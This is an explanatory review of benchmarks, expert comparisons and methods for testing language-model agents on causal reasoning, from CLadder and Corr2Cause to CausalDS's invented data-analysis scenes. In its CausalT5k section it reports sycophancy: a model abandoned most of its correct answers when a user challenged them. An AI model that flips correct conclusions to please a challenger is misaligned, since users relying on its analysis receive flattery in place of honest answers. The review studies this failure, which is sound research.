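# Evaluating language-model agents on causal reasoning: benchmarks, comparisons with experts, and studies of clinical usefulness

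## Causal questions and what it takes to test an agent on them

Causal reasoning is the use of evidence and assumptions to work out what causes what, and how much changing a cause would change an outcome. Medicine depends on it. A doctor choosing between two operations wants to know what each would do for the patient, which is a different question from how the patients who had each operation fared. The mathematics goes back to 1923, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced a notation for the outcomes that the same subject would have under different treatments. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, review three frameworks developed since then and show that they largely translate into one another.

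Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now carry out causal analyses. Given a data file and a place to run code, a model can choose a method, apply it and report how much a treatment helps. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks (sets of tasks with an answer key), comparisons with expert analysts, and studies in which clinicians rate or use the model's output. The answer key is hard to produce because nobody can directly observe how much better one treatment works than another for a given patient. If a patient had one operation, nobody can see how that patient would have fared with a different one.

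### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three levels with one hypothetical drug.

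A quarter of the patients in their example have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and no other patient does. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, as do 70% of those who don't. All other patients who take the drug die, while 30% of those who don't take it survive.

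Association concerns what we observe. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it. Anyone could calculate these figures from the hospital's records and could easily conclude that the drug saves lives.

Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts. If a health official gave the drug to every patient, 25% would survive; if nobody got it, 40% would. So the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable from outside, which distinguishes P(survival | do(drug)), here 25%, from P(survival | drug), here 74%. Both figures equal the share of resistant patients, since only they survive the drug. Resistant patients make up 74% of those whom physicians chose to treat and 25% of all patients.

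Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in cases whose outcome is known, such as whether patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. In this model, about 2% of them would have. Of the patients who survived without the drug, about 89% would have died on it. The physicians were therefore right to withhold the drug from nearly all of the untreated patients. No experiment could yield the 2% figure, because the patients who died can no longer be given the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate it from the model's equations.

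Interventional and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse because both concern things that have not happened. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. A player who can win $10,000 by calling a coin toss correctly calls heads and loses. Heads and tails give the same chance of winning, so the interventional effect of the call is zero. But this toss came up tails, so the player would have won by calling tails, and the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

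Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal system, even complete knowledge of one level is not enough to answer some questions at the levels above it without further assumptions. ("Almost every" is meant technically, so a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.) An agent that answers an interventional question from ordinary hospital records is therefore relying on assumptions, either from the wording of the task or from its own background knowledge. A fair test has to provide enough assumptions for the answer to follow.

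### Causal models and graphs

The drug example is a structural causal model. Such a model has background variables (here, resistance and some chance factors), with a probability distribution over them, and observed variables (here, blood pressure, drug and survival). It also has one equation for each observed variable, which determines that variable's value from its direct causes and the background factors. Each equation is written v ← f(pa, u), where v is the observed variable, pa is its direct causes, or "parents", and u is the background factors.

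The arrow matters because the equation runs in one direction. Changing the drug changes survival, but not the other way around. To intervene, one replaces the drug's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation as it was. To compute a counterfactual, one first keeps only the background values that fit what happened to the patient, then replaces the drug's equation and recomputes the outcome with those same values.

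A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly affect which others, without giving the formulas. In the drug example, arrows run from resistance to blood pressure, from blood pressure to the drug, and from both resistance and the drug to survival. Missing arrows express much of what is being assumed. For instance, leaving out an arrow from blood pressure to survival means assuming that high blood pressure does not itself kill these patients.

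Three roles that a variable can have in a causal graph come up often. A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, because richer and better-educated people have more bookshelves and also see the dentist more. A mediator lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Cholesterol is a mediator if exercise prevents heart attacks by lowering it. An instrument changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. A genetic variant whose only role is to code for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, could be an instrument for studying that protein's effects.

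A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it can bias a study in a less obvious way. For example, gallbladder inflammation and severe diabetes both put people in hospital. Most inpatients with mild diabetes are there for another reason, so a study of inpatients may find milder diabetes among those with inflamed gallbladders even if neither condition affects the other, as Glymour (2026) warns in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) raised the same concern in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* about research on people whom hospitals had admitted or tested during the pandemic.

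These roles determine which variables an analyst should adjust for, or hold constant, when comparing treatments. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion. Adjusting for a mediator hides part of the effect, and adjusting for a collider can create an association where there was none.

### The kidney-stone example

The best-known worked example uses real patients. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones, including open surgery (treatment A) and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation (treatment B). They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the counts by stone size:

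| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 357 |
| Large stones (2 cm or more) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 343 |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 700 |

A does better than B on both small and large stones, but B does better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because doctors tended to send the difficult cases to open surgery (A). Of the patients with large stones, 77% had A, while 76% of those with small stones had B. Stone size is a confounder because it affects both the choice of treatment and its success.

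The adjustment formula removes its influence. For treatment X, outcome Y and confounder Z it reads:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In words, take the success rate of the treatment within each stone size, weight it by the share of *all* patients who have stones of that size, and add up. Small stones make up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%, and large stones 343, or 49%. Then:

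Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.475 + 0.358 = 0.833

Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.442 + 0.337 = 0.779

So about 83% of treatments would succeed if everybody had A, and about 78% if everybody had B, which reverses the ranking in the raw comparison. Only the weights differ. In the raw comparison, small stones count for 25% of A's average and 77% of B's.

The formula holds under three conditions. Both treatments must occur at each stone size. The variables in Z must not be effects of the treatment. They must also block every "backdoor" path, which is a route between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The invented drug meets these conditions with blood pressure as Z, and the formula gives the correct 25% instead of the misleading 74%.

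The table alone can't show that the conditions hold. Suppose the rows instead recorded something the operation changes, such as whether the patient developed an infection afterwards, and the counts were the same. The row variable would then be a mediator. With no other confounding, the raw totals would give the right answer, and B would be the better treatment. Pearl points out that a graph of this shape, with an arrow between every pair of variables, has no testable implications, so the answer rests entirely on the assumptions. A causal question based on these counts therefore has no answer unless the agent is also told what the rows mean.

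### Estimand, identification, estimation

The calculation above combined three steps. The first is choosing the estimand, the exact quantity to be calculated. "Does A work better?" is too vague to be one. The difference in success rate if all 700 patients had A rather than B is an estimand, and comes to 5.4 percentage points. The same difference for only the patients who actually had A is another, and comes to 4.8, because a larger share of them had large stones. Both are valid, but an agent that computes one will be marked wrong if the answer key contains only the other.

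Identification means showing that the available kind of data would determine the estimand under stated assumptions. In the kidney-stone example, the graph and the adjustment formula show this, and they would do so even if no patient had yet been treated. Estimation means computing the quantity from a finite sample, with its uncertainty. The standard error of the 5.4-point difference is about 3.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +12. So even if the graph is correct, data from 700 patients do not quite establish that treatment A is better, a limitation that textbook retellings tend to leave out.

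An agent can fail at one of these and succeed at the others. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, object to scoring only the final number because a coding error in a sound design can earn the same mark as a design that was wrong from the start. A bad design can also produce nearly the right number by luck.

### When the right answer is no answer

So far stone size has been the only confounder considered. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, suggests another. The availability of an experienced surgeon could have influenced both which operation a patient had and how well it went. Accounting for it might reverse the ranking again, but the table doesn't record it, so there is no way to know. Choosing treatments at random would have avoided the problem, because a coin toss has no causes in common with the patient's recovery.

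How completely a hidden cause can block an answer is clear from a small example by Bareinboim and colleagues. Half of all patients took a treatment, and half of each group recovered. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. But their equations also allow for a quite different world, with four equally common types of patient who differ in two hidden traits:

- patients with the first trait, with or without the second, recover whatever anyone does;
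- patients with only the second trait recover if they take the treatment and not otherwise;
- patients with neither trait never recover.

Suppose also that only patients with both traits or neither take the treatment, so the patients it would help never get it. The records in this world are identical to those in the world where the treatment is useless, yet treating everyone in this world would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

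Neither more patients nor a better estimator would help. An agent that has only these records, and no grounds for ruling out hidden causes, should abstain, which means declining to name an effect. Pearl wanted automated systems to do this, and wrote that on such a query the engine should "exit with FAILURE".

Data that don't support a single number can still support a range, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) deals with such ranges. In the example, a quarter of all patients took the treatment and recovered. If the untreated half also took it, all of them might recover, or none might. This gives a wide but still informative range for recovery under universal treatment, from 25% to 75%.

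Whether an agent should abstain depends on the assumptions the task gives it. If the task states that stone size is the only confounder, refusing to answer is a mistake. A test of abstention also has to include many answerable questions, because an agent that always abstains will get every unanswerable one right.

### What makes a system an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. For example, the model writes code to tabulate success by stone size, and the software runs the code and adds the output to the model's input. The model then generates its next step, which might be to query a database or request an experiment, and the loop continues until the model submits an answer. The software, with its tools, memory and rules about when to stop, is called the scaffold.

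An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. One scaffold might include a good statistics library and allow fifty steps, while another stops after five. The same model could finish the kidney-stone analysis in the first and fail to finish it in the second, even though its ability to reason about confounding is the same. A scaffold can also make a model look more capable than it is. If its built-in instructions include a reminder to list possible confounders before choosing a method, whoever wrote the reminder did part of the reasoning. Running every model in the same scaffold, as *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) does, makes comparisons fairer, although a given scaffold may still suit one model better than another.

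### Where reference answers come from

Examiners score a response by comparing it with a reference answer. The most exact way to get that answer is to compute it from a structural causal model that the examiners wrote, because they then know the truth at all three levels, including counterfactuals. However, these tests are less like real work. The equations are probably tidier than anything in a hospital, and an agent may do well by picking up patterns specific to the generator. If a written story accompanies the data, it also has to convey the graph accurately, or graders will mark a sensible reading as wrong.

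Examiners can instead take the answer from a published study. The data are then real, including their gaps and oddities. But a published estimate rests on assumptions that may be false, and another defensible design could give a different number. If an agent's answer differs from the paper's, either may be wrong. A randomised trial is a more reliable reference, though it has sampling error and its patients may differ from those in the agent's data.

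Some questions, such as whether a body of evidence justifies prescribing a drug, cannot be settled by calculation, so the reference answer has to come from expert judgement. Experts disagree and can share a blind spot, so that answer depends partly on who was on the panel. Researchers who use expert judgement should report inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent judges give the same item the same rating, often corrected for chance.

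Published answers also create a risk of contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers may have been in the model's training data. The kidney-stone example is heavily contaminated because it appears in textbooks, papers and blog posts, so a model that answers it correctly may be remembering the answer. Critics call a model that repeats causal facts from its training data a "causal parrot".

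Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate recall from reasoning by building questions from texts published after the start of 2024, later than the training data of the four models they tested. All four did markedly worse on these questions than on older sets. This suggests that the models may have relied on recall for the older sets, but the new questions also differed from the old ones in ways other than date. The models are also several generations out of date. Freshly generated questions rule out memorised answers, but a model can still use general knowledge. If the story is about smoking and lung disease, for example, it can guess which causes which without reading further.

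### Scores, experts and patients

Suppose an agent gets 90% on a set of problems like the kidney-stone one. This benchmark score measures agreement with the reference answers on those problems. Judging whether 90% is good requires an expert baseline, which is the measured performance of qualified people on the same tasks, with the same data, comparable tools and enough time. Trained epidemiologists might get 99%, or they might get 75%, perhaps because the problems are hard or the answer key has errors. The baseline also depends on which experts took part and how much effort they put in, so a claim that an agent "matches experts" means little without those details.

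Clinical utility means benefit to clinical decisions or to patients. An agent could equal the epidemiologists and still change nothing if surgeons already choose the right operation or do not trust its advice. It could do harm if they trust it too much and follow its occasional mistakes. Researchers therefore have to compare decisions, and preferably patients' outcomes, with and without the agent. Whether the agent helps is itself an interventional question, and the comparison can be confounded because doctors who choose to use an agent may differ from those who do not, as may their patients. In the most convincing studies, researchers avoid this problem by assigning access at random.

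## Written questions with computed answers: CLadder and its successors

The most direct way to test a model's causal reasoning is to ask a written yes-or-no question that contains all the information needed to answer it. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that writes such questions for all three of Pearl's levels of causal reasoning and calculates the answers from structural causal models. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) count more than 20 later evaluations that have used its data.

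### How CLadder makes a question

The program makes each question by picking a small causal graph, a story that names its variables, a set of probabilities, and one of ten query types. These types include the average effect of a treatment, its effect on the people who took it, and the part of the effect that runs through a mediator. The program calculates the answer and then fills in a template to put the question into words.

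An invented question in the same style might describe a world in which a vaccine affects antibody levels, antibody levels affect infection, and there are no other causal links. It would add that 42% of unvaccinated people and 18% of vaccinated people catch the infection, and ask whether vaccination decreases the chance of infection. A full solution has four steps:

1. Turn the question into an estimand: P(infection | do(vaccine)) − P(infection | do(no vaccine)).
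2. Check the graph. No arrow points into vaccination, so there is no backdoor path, and each interventional probability equals the observed one.
3. Subtract: 18% − 42% = −24 percentage points.
4. Compare the sign with the wording. The chance falls and the question asks about a decrease, so the answer is yes.

A model that skipped the first two steps and compared the percentages would also be right. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, call a question "causally naive" if a calculation from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy is enough to answer it. To check an interventional question, they delete every arrow that leads out of the treatment. If no open path then connects treatment and outcome, observing the treatment and intervening on it give the same result. The vaccine question is naive by this test, but the kidney-stone question is not, because the path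 through stone size remains. When Dai and colleagues sampled questions from their own generator without a filter, 57.9% of the interventional and counterfactual ones were naive.

CLadder has a similar weakness. Clarke and colleagues found that in its average-effect questions, comparing the first two percentages predicts the yes-or-no answer almost perfectly, even when the question lists seven percentages.

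### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Clarke and colleagues used the program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested old and new models on them. "Reasoning" in the table means the model works through intermediate steps before answering.

| | All questions | Average effect | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
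| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |

*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports similar figures for earlier reasoning models on a sample of 100 questions, including 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Models now answer most CLadder questions correctly, and some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions. Dai and colleagues found that a noticeable share of them are ambiguous or leave out information needed to answer them.

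### Calculation or shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning because of the result in the table's last row, which comes from a random forest, a simple statistical classifier. They trained it on superficial features such as the length of the question, a few of its percentages and the presence of words like "increase". It doesn't use graphs, yet it beat every model that answered without reasoning. They also found that four open-weight models, which initially scored between 52% and 64%, all exceeded 94% after further training on 16,000 CLadder examples. CLadder's data has been on the web since 2023, so commercial models may have learned the same patterns.

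The researchers then deleted parts of the questions. Without the background and the causal graph, five frontier models scored only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points lower. This is better evidence of a flaw in the questions than of a flaw in the models. Anyone who read the vaccine question without its causal story would still say yes, and the models could not abstain. With some or all of the percentages missing, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, but part of that could be sensible guessing. A reader who knows only that 18% of vaccinated people fall ill could reasonably guess that the missing figure is higher.

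Deleting single words gave a more worrying result. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", it almost never did. It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time. A system carrying out the four steps would not perform so differently on such similar questions.

Still, shortcuts can't explain all the results in the table. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%. The answer to a collider question is always no if it asks whether one variable affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether it does *not*. A model that had learned the program's patterns should find these questions the easiest, yet GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 69.7%. Reasoning also added 13 points to GPT-5.5's overall score and 9 to GPT-5.6 Sol's, which would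 be surprising if the models were only matching surface patterns. Current models can probably do most of the calculations, but many of the questions don't require them.

Clarke and colleagues argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to other tests. They cite results on CounterBench, an independent set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about variables with abstract names. Eleven models, from a small open one to GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance level. Such similar scores from such different models suggest a problem with the test. The commercial models' prompt required a one-word answer, and Dai and colleagues classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous.

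### From correlation to causation

CLadder's questions state the causal graph, whereas Corr2Cause requires the model to infer what it can about the graph from correlations. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this benchmark. Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables, named only by letters and with no hidden causes. It lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

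Suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. The only graph that fits is A → C ← B, because any other arrangement would make A and B correlate. "A directly causes C" is therefore valid. Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but that A and C become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

"A directly causes B" is true in only the first, so the claim is invalid.

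Fewer than a fifth of the claims are valid, so a model could get about 85% of the test questions right by rejecting every claim. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that are accepted. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, compared with 26.4 for accepting every claim. The best of the 17 models, an older and much smaller one, scored 33.4. These results predate models that reason at length and don't indicate what current models can do.

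The second half of the study remains more relevant than the first. Jin and colleagues trained models on more than 200,000 of these questions, and the best model's score rose to 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they kept the wording but replaced letters such as A, B and C with Z, Y and X. The model had largely learned how the questions looked, and three years later this is still the main worry about models that may have trained on CLadder.

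### Are the models causal parrots?

The survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) describes the causal parrot objection, which is about models reciting facts rather than relying on familiar wording. If models only recite, they should fail when the right answer contradicts what people usually write.

CLadder includes questions whose causal links defy common sense. A vaccine that made infection more likely would be an example. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 95.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 94.2% on the easy set and 94.1% on a set that uses nonsense words, so it was not simply reciting facts about the world.

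Older models did recite familiar associations when they had to analyse raw data. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated data on how a drink affects health and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whether the data showed benefit or harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. The models had to work out the answer from the data rather than from two given percentages, and a model that can't do this may rely on what the name suggests.

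Chi and colleagues addressed the objection differently, by building a test called CausalProbe from texts newer than the models' training data. They collected BBC and *Guardian* articles from January to April 2024 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into 3,461 questions about causes and effects. Claude 3 Opus scored 75.8% on the easy version and 69.2% on the hard one, compared with 99.1% on COPA, a question set from 2011 or earlier.

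Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the freshness of the material, but three of the four models did better on CausalNet, a recent set written by ChatGPT, than on e-CARE, whose source text dates from 2020 or earlier. The hard version also includes false cause-and-effect pairs meant to mislead, which would make it harder regardless of the material's age. Some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced it, was weaker than some of the models tested. The articles are no longer new, so a current model could well have been trained on them.

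The objection also depends on models being able to recite causal knowledge accurately. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked models to identify confounders in the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial for which experts had published lists of them. The models were only slightly more likely to label a variable a confounder if the experts had done so, even though text about the lists was in their training data. Their answers also changed with the order of the options. These models would therefore have been an unreliable source of background knowledge for an analyst.

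### Training a general causal reasoner

If models learn the patterns of the program that writes their questions, varying the questions more could help. Dai and colleagues built UniCo, a generator that covers 18 types of query, six for each of Pearl's levels. It can present the same problem as symbols, a Python program or a story. In the program version, an intervention is an input that overwrites the treatment variable just after the code sets it. UniCo also rejects many causally naive questions.

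Three small open models were trained on 66,603 examples. One of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 25.1% to 53.0% on new UniCo questions. Without this training, Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 34.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, scored 46.1%. These scores are much lower than those on CLadder, partly because most UniCo questions ask for a number instead of a yes or no. Even after training, Qwen3-8B scored only 34.7% on one of the basic types of counterfactual question.

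Clarke and colleagues warn about gains like this one, measured on questions from the same program that wrote the training data. The results on seven outside benchmarks, including CLadder and Corr2Cause, are more persuasive. Models trained on UniCo beat models trained on two rival datasets there by an average of 8.1%. Dai and colleagues also report that the trained models' explanations matched their answers more faithfully on medical, legal and tabular problems, a welcome side effect that doesn't show the answers were correct.

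### Refusing when the evidence is insufficient

CLadder and Corr2Cause never reward a model for asking for more information. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do so, using 5,147 short scenarios, each followed by a causal claim. Some scenarios describe a sound design, such as a randomised trial, and the model should accept the claim. Others contain one of ten traps, such as confounding or survivorship bias (looking only at the cases that succeeded). In more than 3,000 cases, a full answer must name the problem, ask for the missing information that would settle it, and decline to endorse the claim. A model gets no credit for saying only that more research is needed. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better but are also more experienced. The model should ask whether anyone has compared players of equal skill.

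Scoring valid and invalid claims separately shows whether a model rejects claims too readily. In a set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. For example, it rejected the claim that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. GPT-5.2 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones.

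Geng and colleagues also challenged models after they had answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96.7% correct to 27.3%, and GPT-5.2 from 87.8% to 84.5%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8% to 87.2%. Sonnet 4.5 changed three-quarters of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, so it mostly changed its answer whenever it was challenged. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, likewise attributes much of the failure to how models express answers under pressure rather than to missing causal knowledge.

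In another experiment, on 1,000 cases, five models spotted the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. In about half of all cases, they named the flaw but still failed to reject the claim. The severity of this problem depends on which cases are used and how answers are scored. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both a correct diagnosis and a correct verdict in 32.0% of these cases, but it gave the right verdict in 98.5% of a different set from the same benchmark.

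The answer key is also more open to dispute than CLadder's. Students wrote the original scenarios, language models produced variations, and people and software checked the results. In one case, the claim is that printing money to cover deficits caused the hyperinflation in Weimar Germany. The key marks this as invalid because the scenario offers no comparison with other policies. All six models accepted the claim, as many economic historians would. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history, where it's often debatable how much evidence a causal claim needs.

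### Statistical traps in raw data

CausalPitfalls, the benchmark in which Du and colleagues reported the brand-name experiment, moves a step closer to data analysis. It covers six families of trap:

- confounding and selection bias;
- confusing observation with experiment;
- counterfactuals;
- mediation;
- working out the direction of cause and effect;
- carrying a result over to another population.

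These divide into 15 challenges, each with five simulated datasets and five versions of the question. The easiest version names the confounder and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Du and colleagues had ten models answer questions in two ways, directly from the raw data and by writing code to analyse the data and then interpreting the output. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the available marks directly and 43.0% with code. Code raised GPT-4.1's score much more, from 25.2% to 37.3%, but Mistral-7B's score fell from 14.4% to 7.7% because its programs often failed to run.

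Writing code helped most when the hints were removed. On the hardest versions, o4-mini scored 17.8% answering directly and 32.8% with code, while on the easiest, code slightly lowered its score. Code helped little on counterfactual questions, where no model reached 20% with or without it. This is plausible because a program can tabulate recovery rates by age, but the table doesn't determine what those rates mean for a patient who had the other treatment. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between the two methods is now more informative than the scores.

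Du and colleagues used GPT-4o with a detailed marking scheme to grade responses to the open questions. To check its grading, three statistics PhD students graded 150 of the responses by hand. GPT-4o's marks differed from theirs by an average of 11 points on a 100-point scale, which Du and colleagues call close agreement. That is good enough to separate o4-mini from Mistral-7B, and some of the errors should cancel out over many responses. But it leaves doubt about small differences such as o4-mini's 2.3-point gain from code, especially if GPT-4o systematically favors one style of answer. The marking scheme also gives credit for explaining the trap, so a model that reaches the right conclusion in one line can lose marks.

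### What the questions leave out

A written question can measure whether a model follows the rules of causal inference once somebody has set up the problem. Following them gets harder as problems grow. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, give models every equation of a causal system, but point out that a model still has to trace effects through many variables and may first have to extract the rules from a long paragraph. Computed answers work well for testing this skill because examiners can vary the size of the system, the wording and the plausibility of the story one at a time.

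In the vaccine question, though, the examiner has done most of an epidemiologist's job by naming the treatment and the outcome, stating that nothing else affects either, and giving exact percentages. In a real study, cautious people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to avoid crowds, and the analyst has to think of that without being told. The analyst also has to decide who counts as vaccinated, deal with missing records and estimate the uncertainty in the 24-point difference. A model could score 100% on CLadder without doing any of this. The same is true of medical questions built on Pearl's three levels if the questions include the relevant facts, even when clinicians rate the answers.

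CausalPitfalls removes some of this help by supplying data and withholding hints, but its datasets are clean and the models it tests write code for one question at a time. CausalDS, by Leban and colleagues, replaces the ready-made percentages with datasets that an agent has to analyse over several steps.

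## Analysing data from invented worlds: CausalDS

CausalDS is a program that generates data-analysis exams. Each question belongs to an invented world, called a scene. A scene has a short written story, a causal model that the agent never sees and, usually, a data file simulated from that model. The agent reads the story, writes and runs code, and submits an answer. Leban and colleagues calculate the right answer from the causal model, as in CLadder.

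### How the program builds a scene

The program first samples a causal graph. It starts from a small pattern, such as a chain, a confounder or an instrument, and sometimes attaches one or two more.

A language model then turns the abstract variables into things from a real field such as farming or epidemiology. It starts from one or two concepts in CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. The hard part is naming variables that have no arrow between them, because a sensible reader will infer a different graph if the names suggest one. A second session of the model checks every arrow and every missing arrow, and the first session revises the names in response. Of the 895 scenes in the first batch, 146 failed at this stage.

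Next, a model writes a story of two to four paragraphs, and another session compares it with the graph. The model has to revise the story if it omits a variable or a causal link, or reverses a link. Only five scenes in the first batch failed this check.

The program then gives each variable an equation and simulates the data. Some equations are linear, while others level off, switch on at a threshold, or come from small random neural networks.

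The last step adds measurement error. In the clean version of a scene, every observed variable has its own accurate column. In the noisy versions, the program replaces up to six variables with several imperfect readings each. For example, a farming dataset might contain three unreliable measurements of erosion instead of its true value. A calibration file gives the true values for some of the rows, from 15% in the mildest noisy version to 4% in the most severe. The agent has to learn from these rows how the readings relate to the true values and then apply that to the rest of the data.

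The calibration file can mislead an agent because the program picks its rows to cover the full range of each variable, which weakens the relationships between variables. If the outcome is one of the noisy variables, an agent that estimates the effect from the calibration rows alone will get an answer biased toward zero.

Noise makes estimation harder without changing what is identifiable. Each reading depends on a single underlying variable, so it cannot create or remove a confounder, and agents are instructed to judge identifiability from the variables in the story. To check that noise makes questions harder, Leban and colleagues gave two models ten answerable questions, each in three versions. For one model, Kimi K2.6, the median error score among valid answers rose from 0.005 with clean data to 0.149 with the second-noisiest kind.

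### Irrigation and soil erosion

One scene concerns the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has recorded it, so it is a hidden confounder. The subsidy is a valid instrument, since it affects erosion only through irrigation and shares no causes with erosion. Many agents concluded that having this instrument was enough to find the average effect of irrigation on all fields.

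A made-up example shows why it isn't. Suppose 60% of fields have permeable soil, and farmers irrigate only those fields, and only if they receive the subsidy. Erosion averages 10 tonnes per hectare on fields without the subsidy and 13 tonnes on fields with it. The subsidy caused this 3-tonne difference by changing irrigation on 60% of fields, so irrigation must have added 3 / 0.6 = 5 tonnes per hectare on those fields.

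On the other 40% nobody ever irrigates, with or without the subsidy. Call the unknown effect there e. The average effect on all fields is then:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × e

If irrigation would do nothing on the less permeable soil, the average effect is 3 tonnes. If it would add 10 tonnes there, the average effect is 7 tonnes. The records are identical in both cases, so the agent should abstain. It could get 5 tonnes by assuming that irrigation has the same effect everywhere, but the instructions for the identification questions rule out that assumption.

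An analyst can sometimes estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder. Suppose instead that irrigation caused erosion only by increasing runoff, which had been measured, and that soil permeability did not directly affect runoff. An analyst could then estimate the effect in two parts. Nothing confounds irrigation and runoff, so a plain comparison gives the first part. The only backdoor path between runoff and erosion passes through irrigation, so comparing fields with the same irrigation status gives the second. If irrigation raised the share of fields with heavy runoff from 20% to 70%, and heavy runoff added 6 tonnes of erosion, the effect of irrigation would be 0.5 × 6 = 3 tonnes. Statisticians call this the front-door method. CausalDS includes both kinds of scene, so an agent can't do well by abstaining whenever a story includes a hidden confounder.

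### How the program scores an answer

The *pass rate* covers questions with a definite right answer, such as whether an effect is positive or whether it is identifiable. It also covers every question on which the agent should have abstained or did abstain. An agent therefore fails if it gives a number for the irrigation effect or abstains on the front-door version.

For a numerical estimate, the program calculates a *normalised error*, which is the distance from the true value divided by one plus the size of the true value. If the true effect is 3 and the agent answers 4, the error is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

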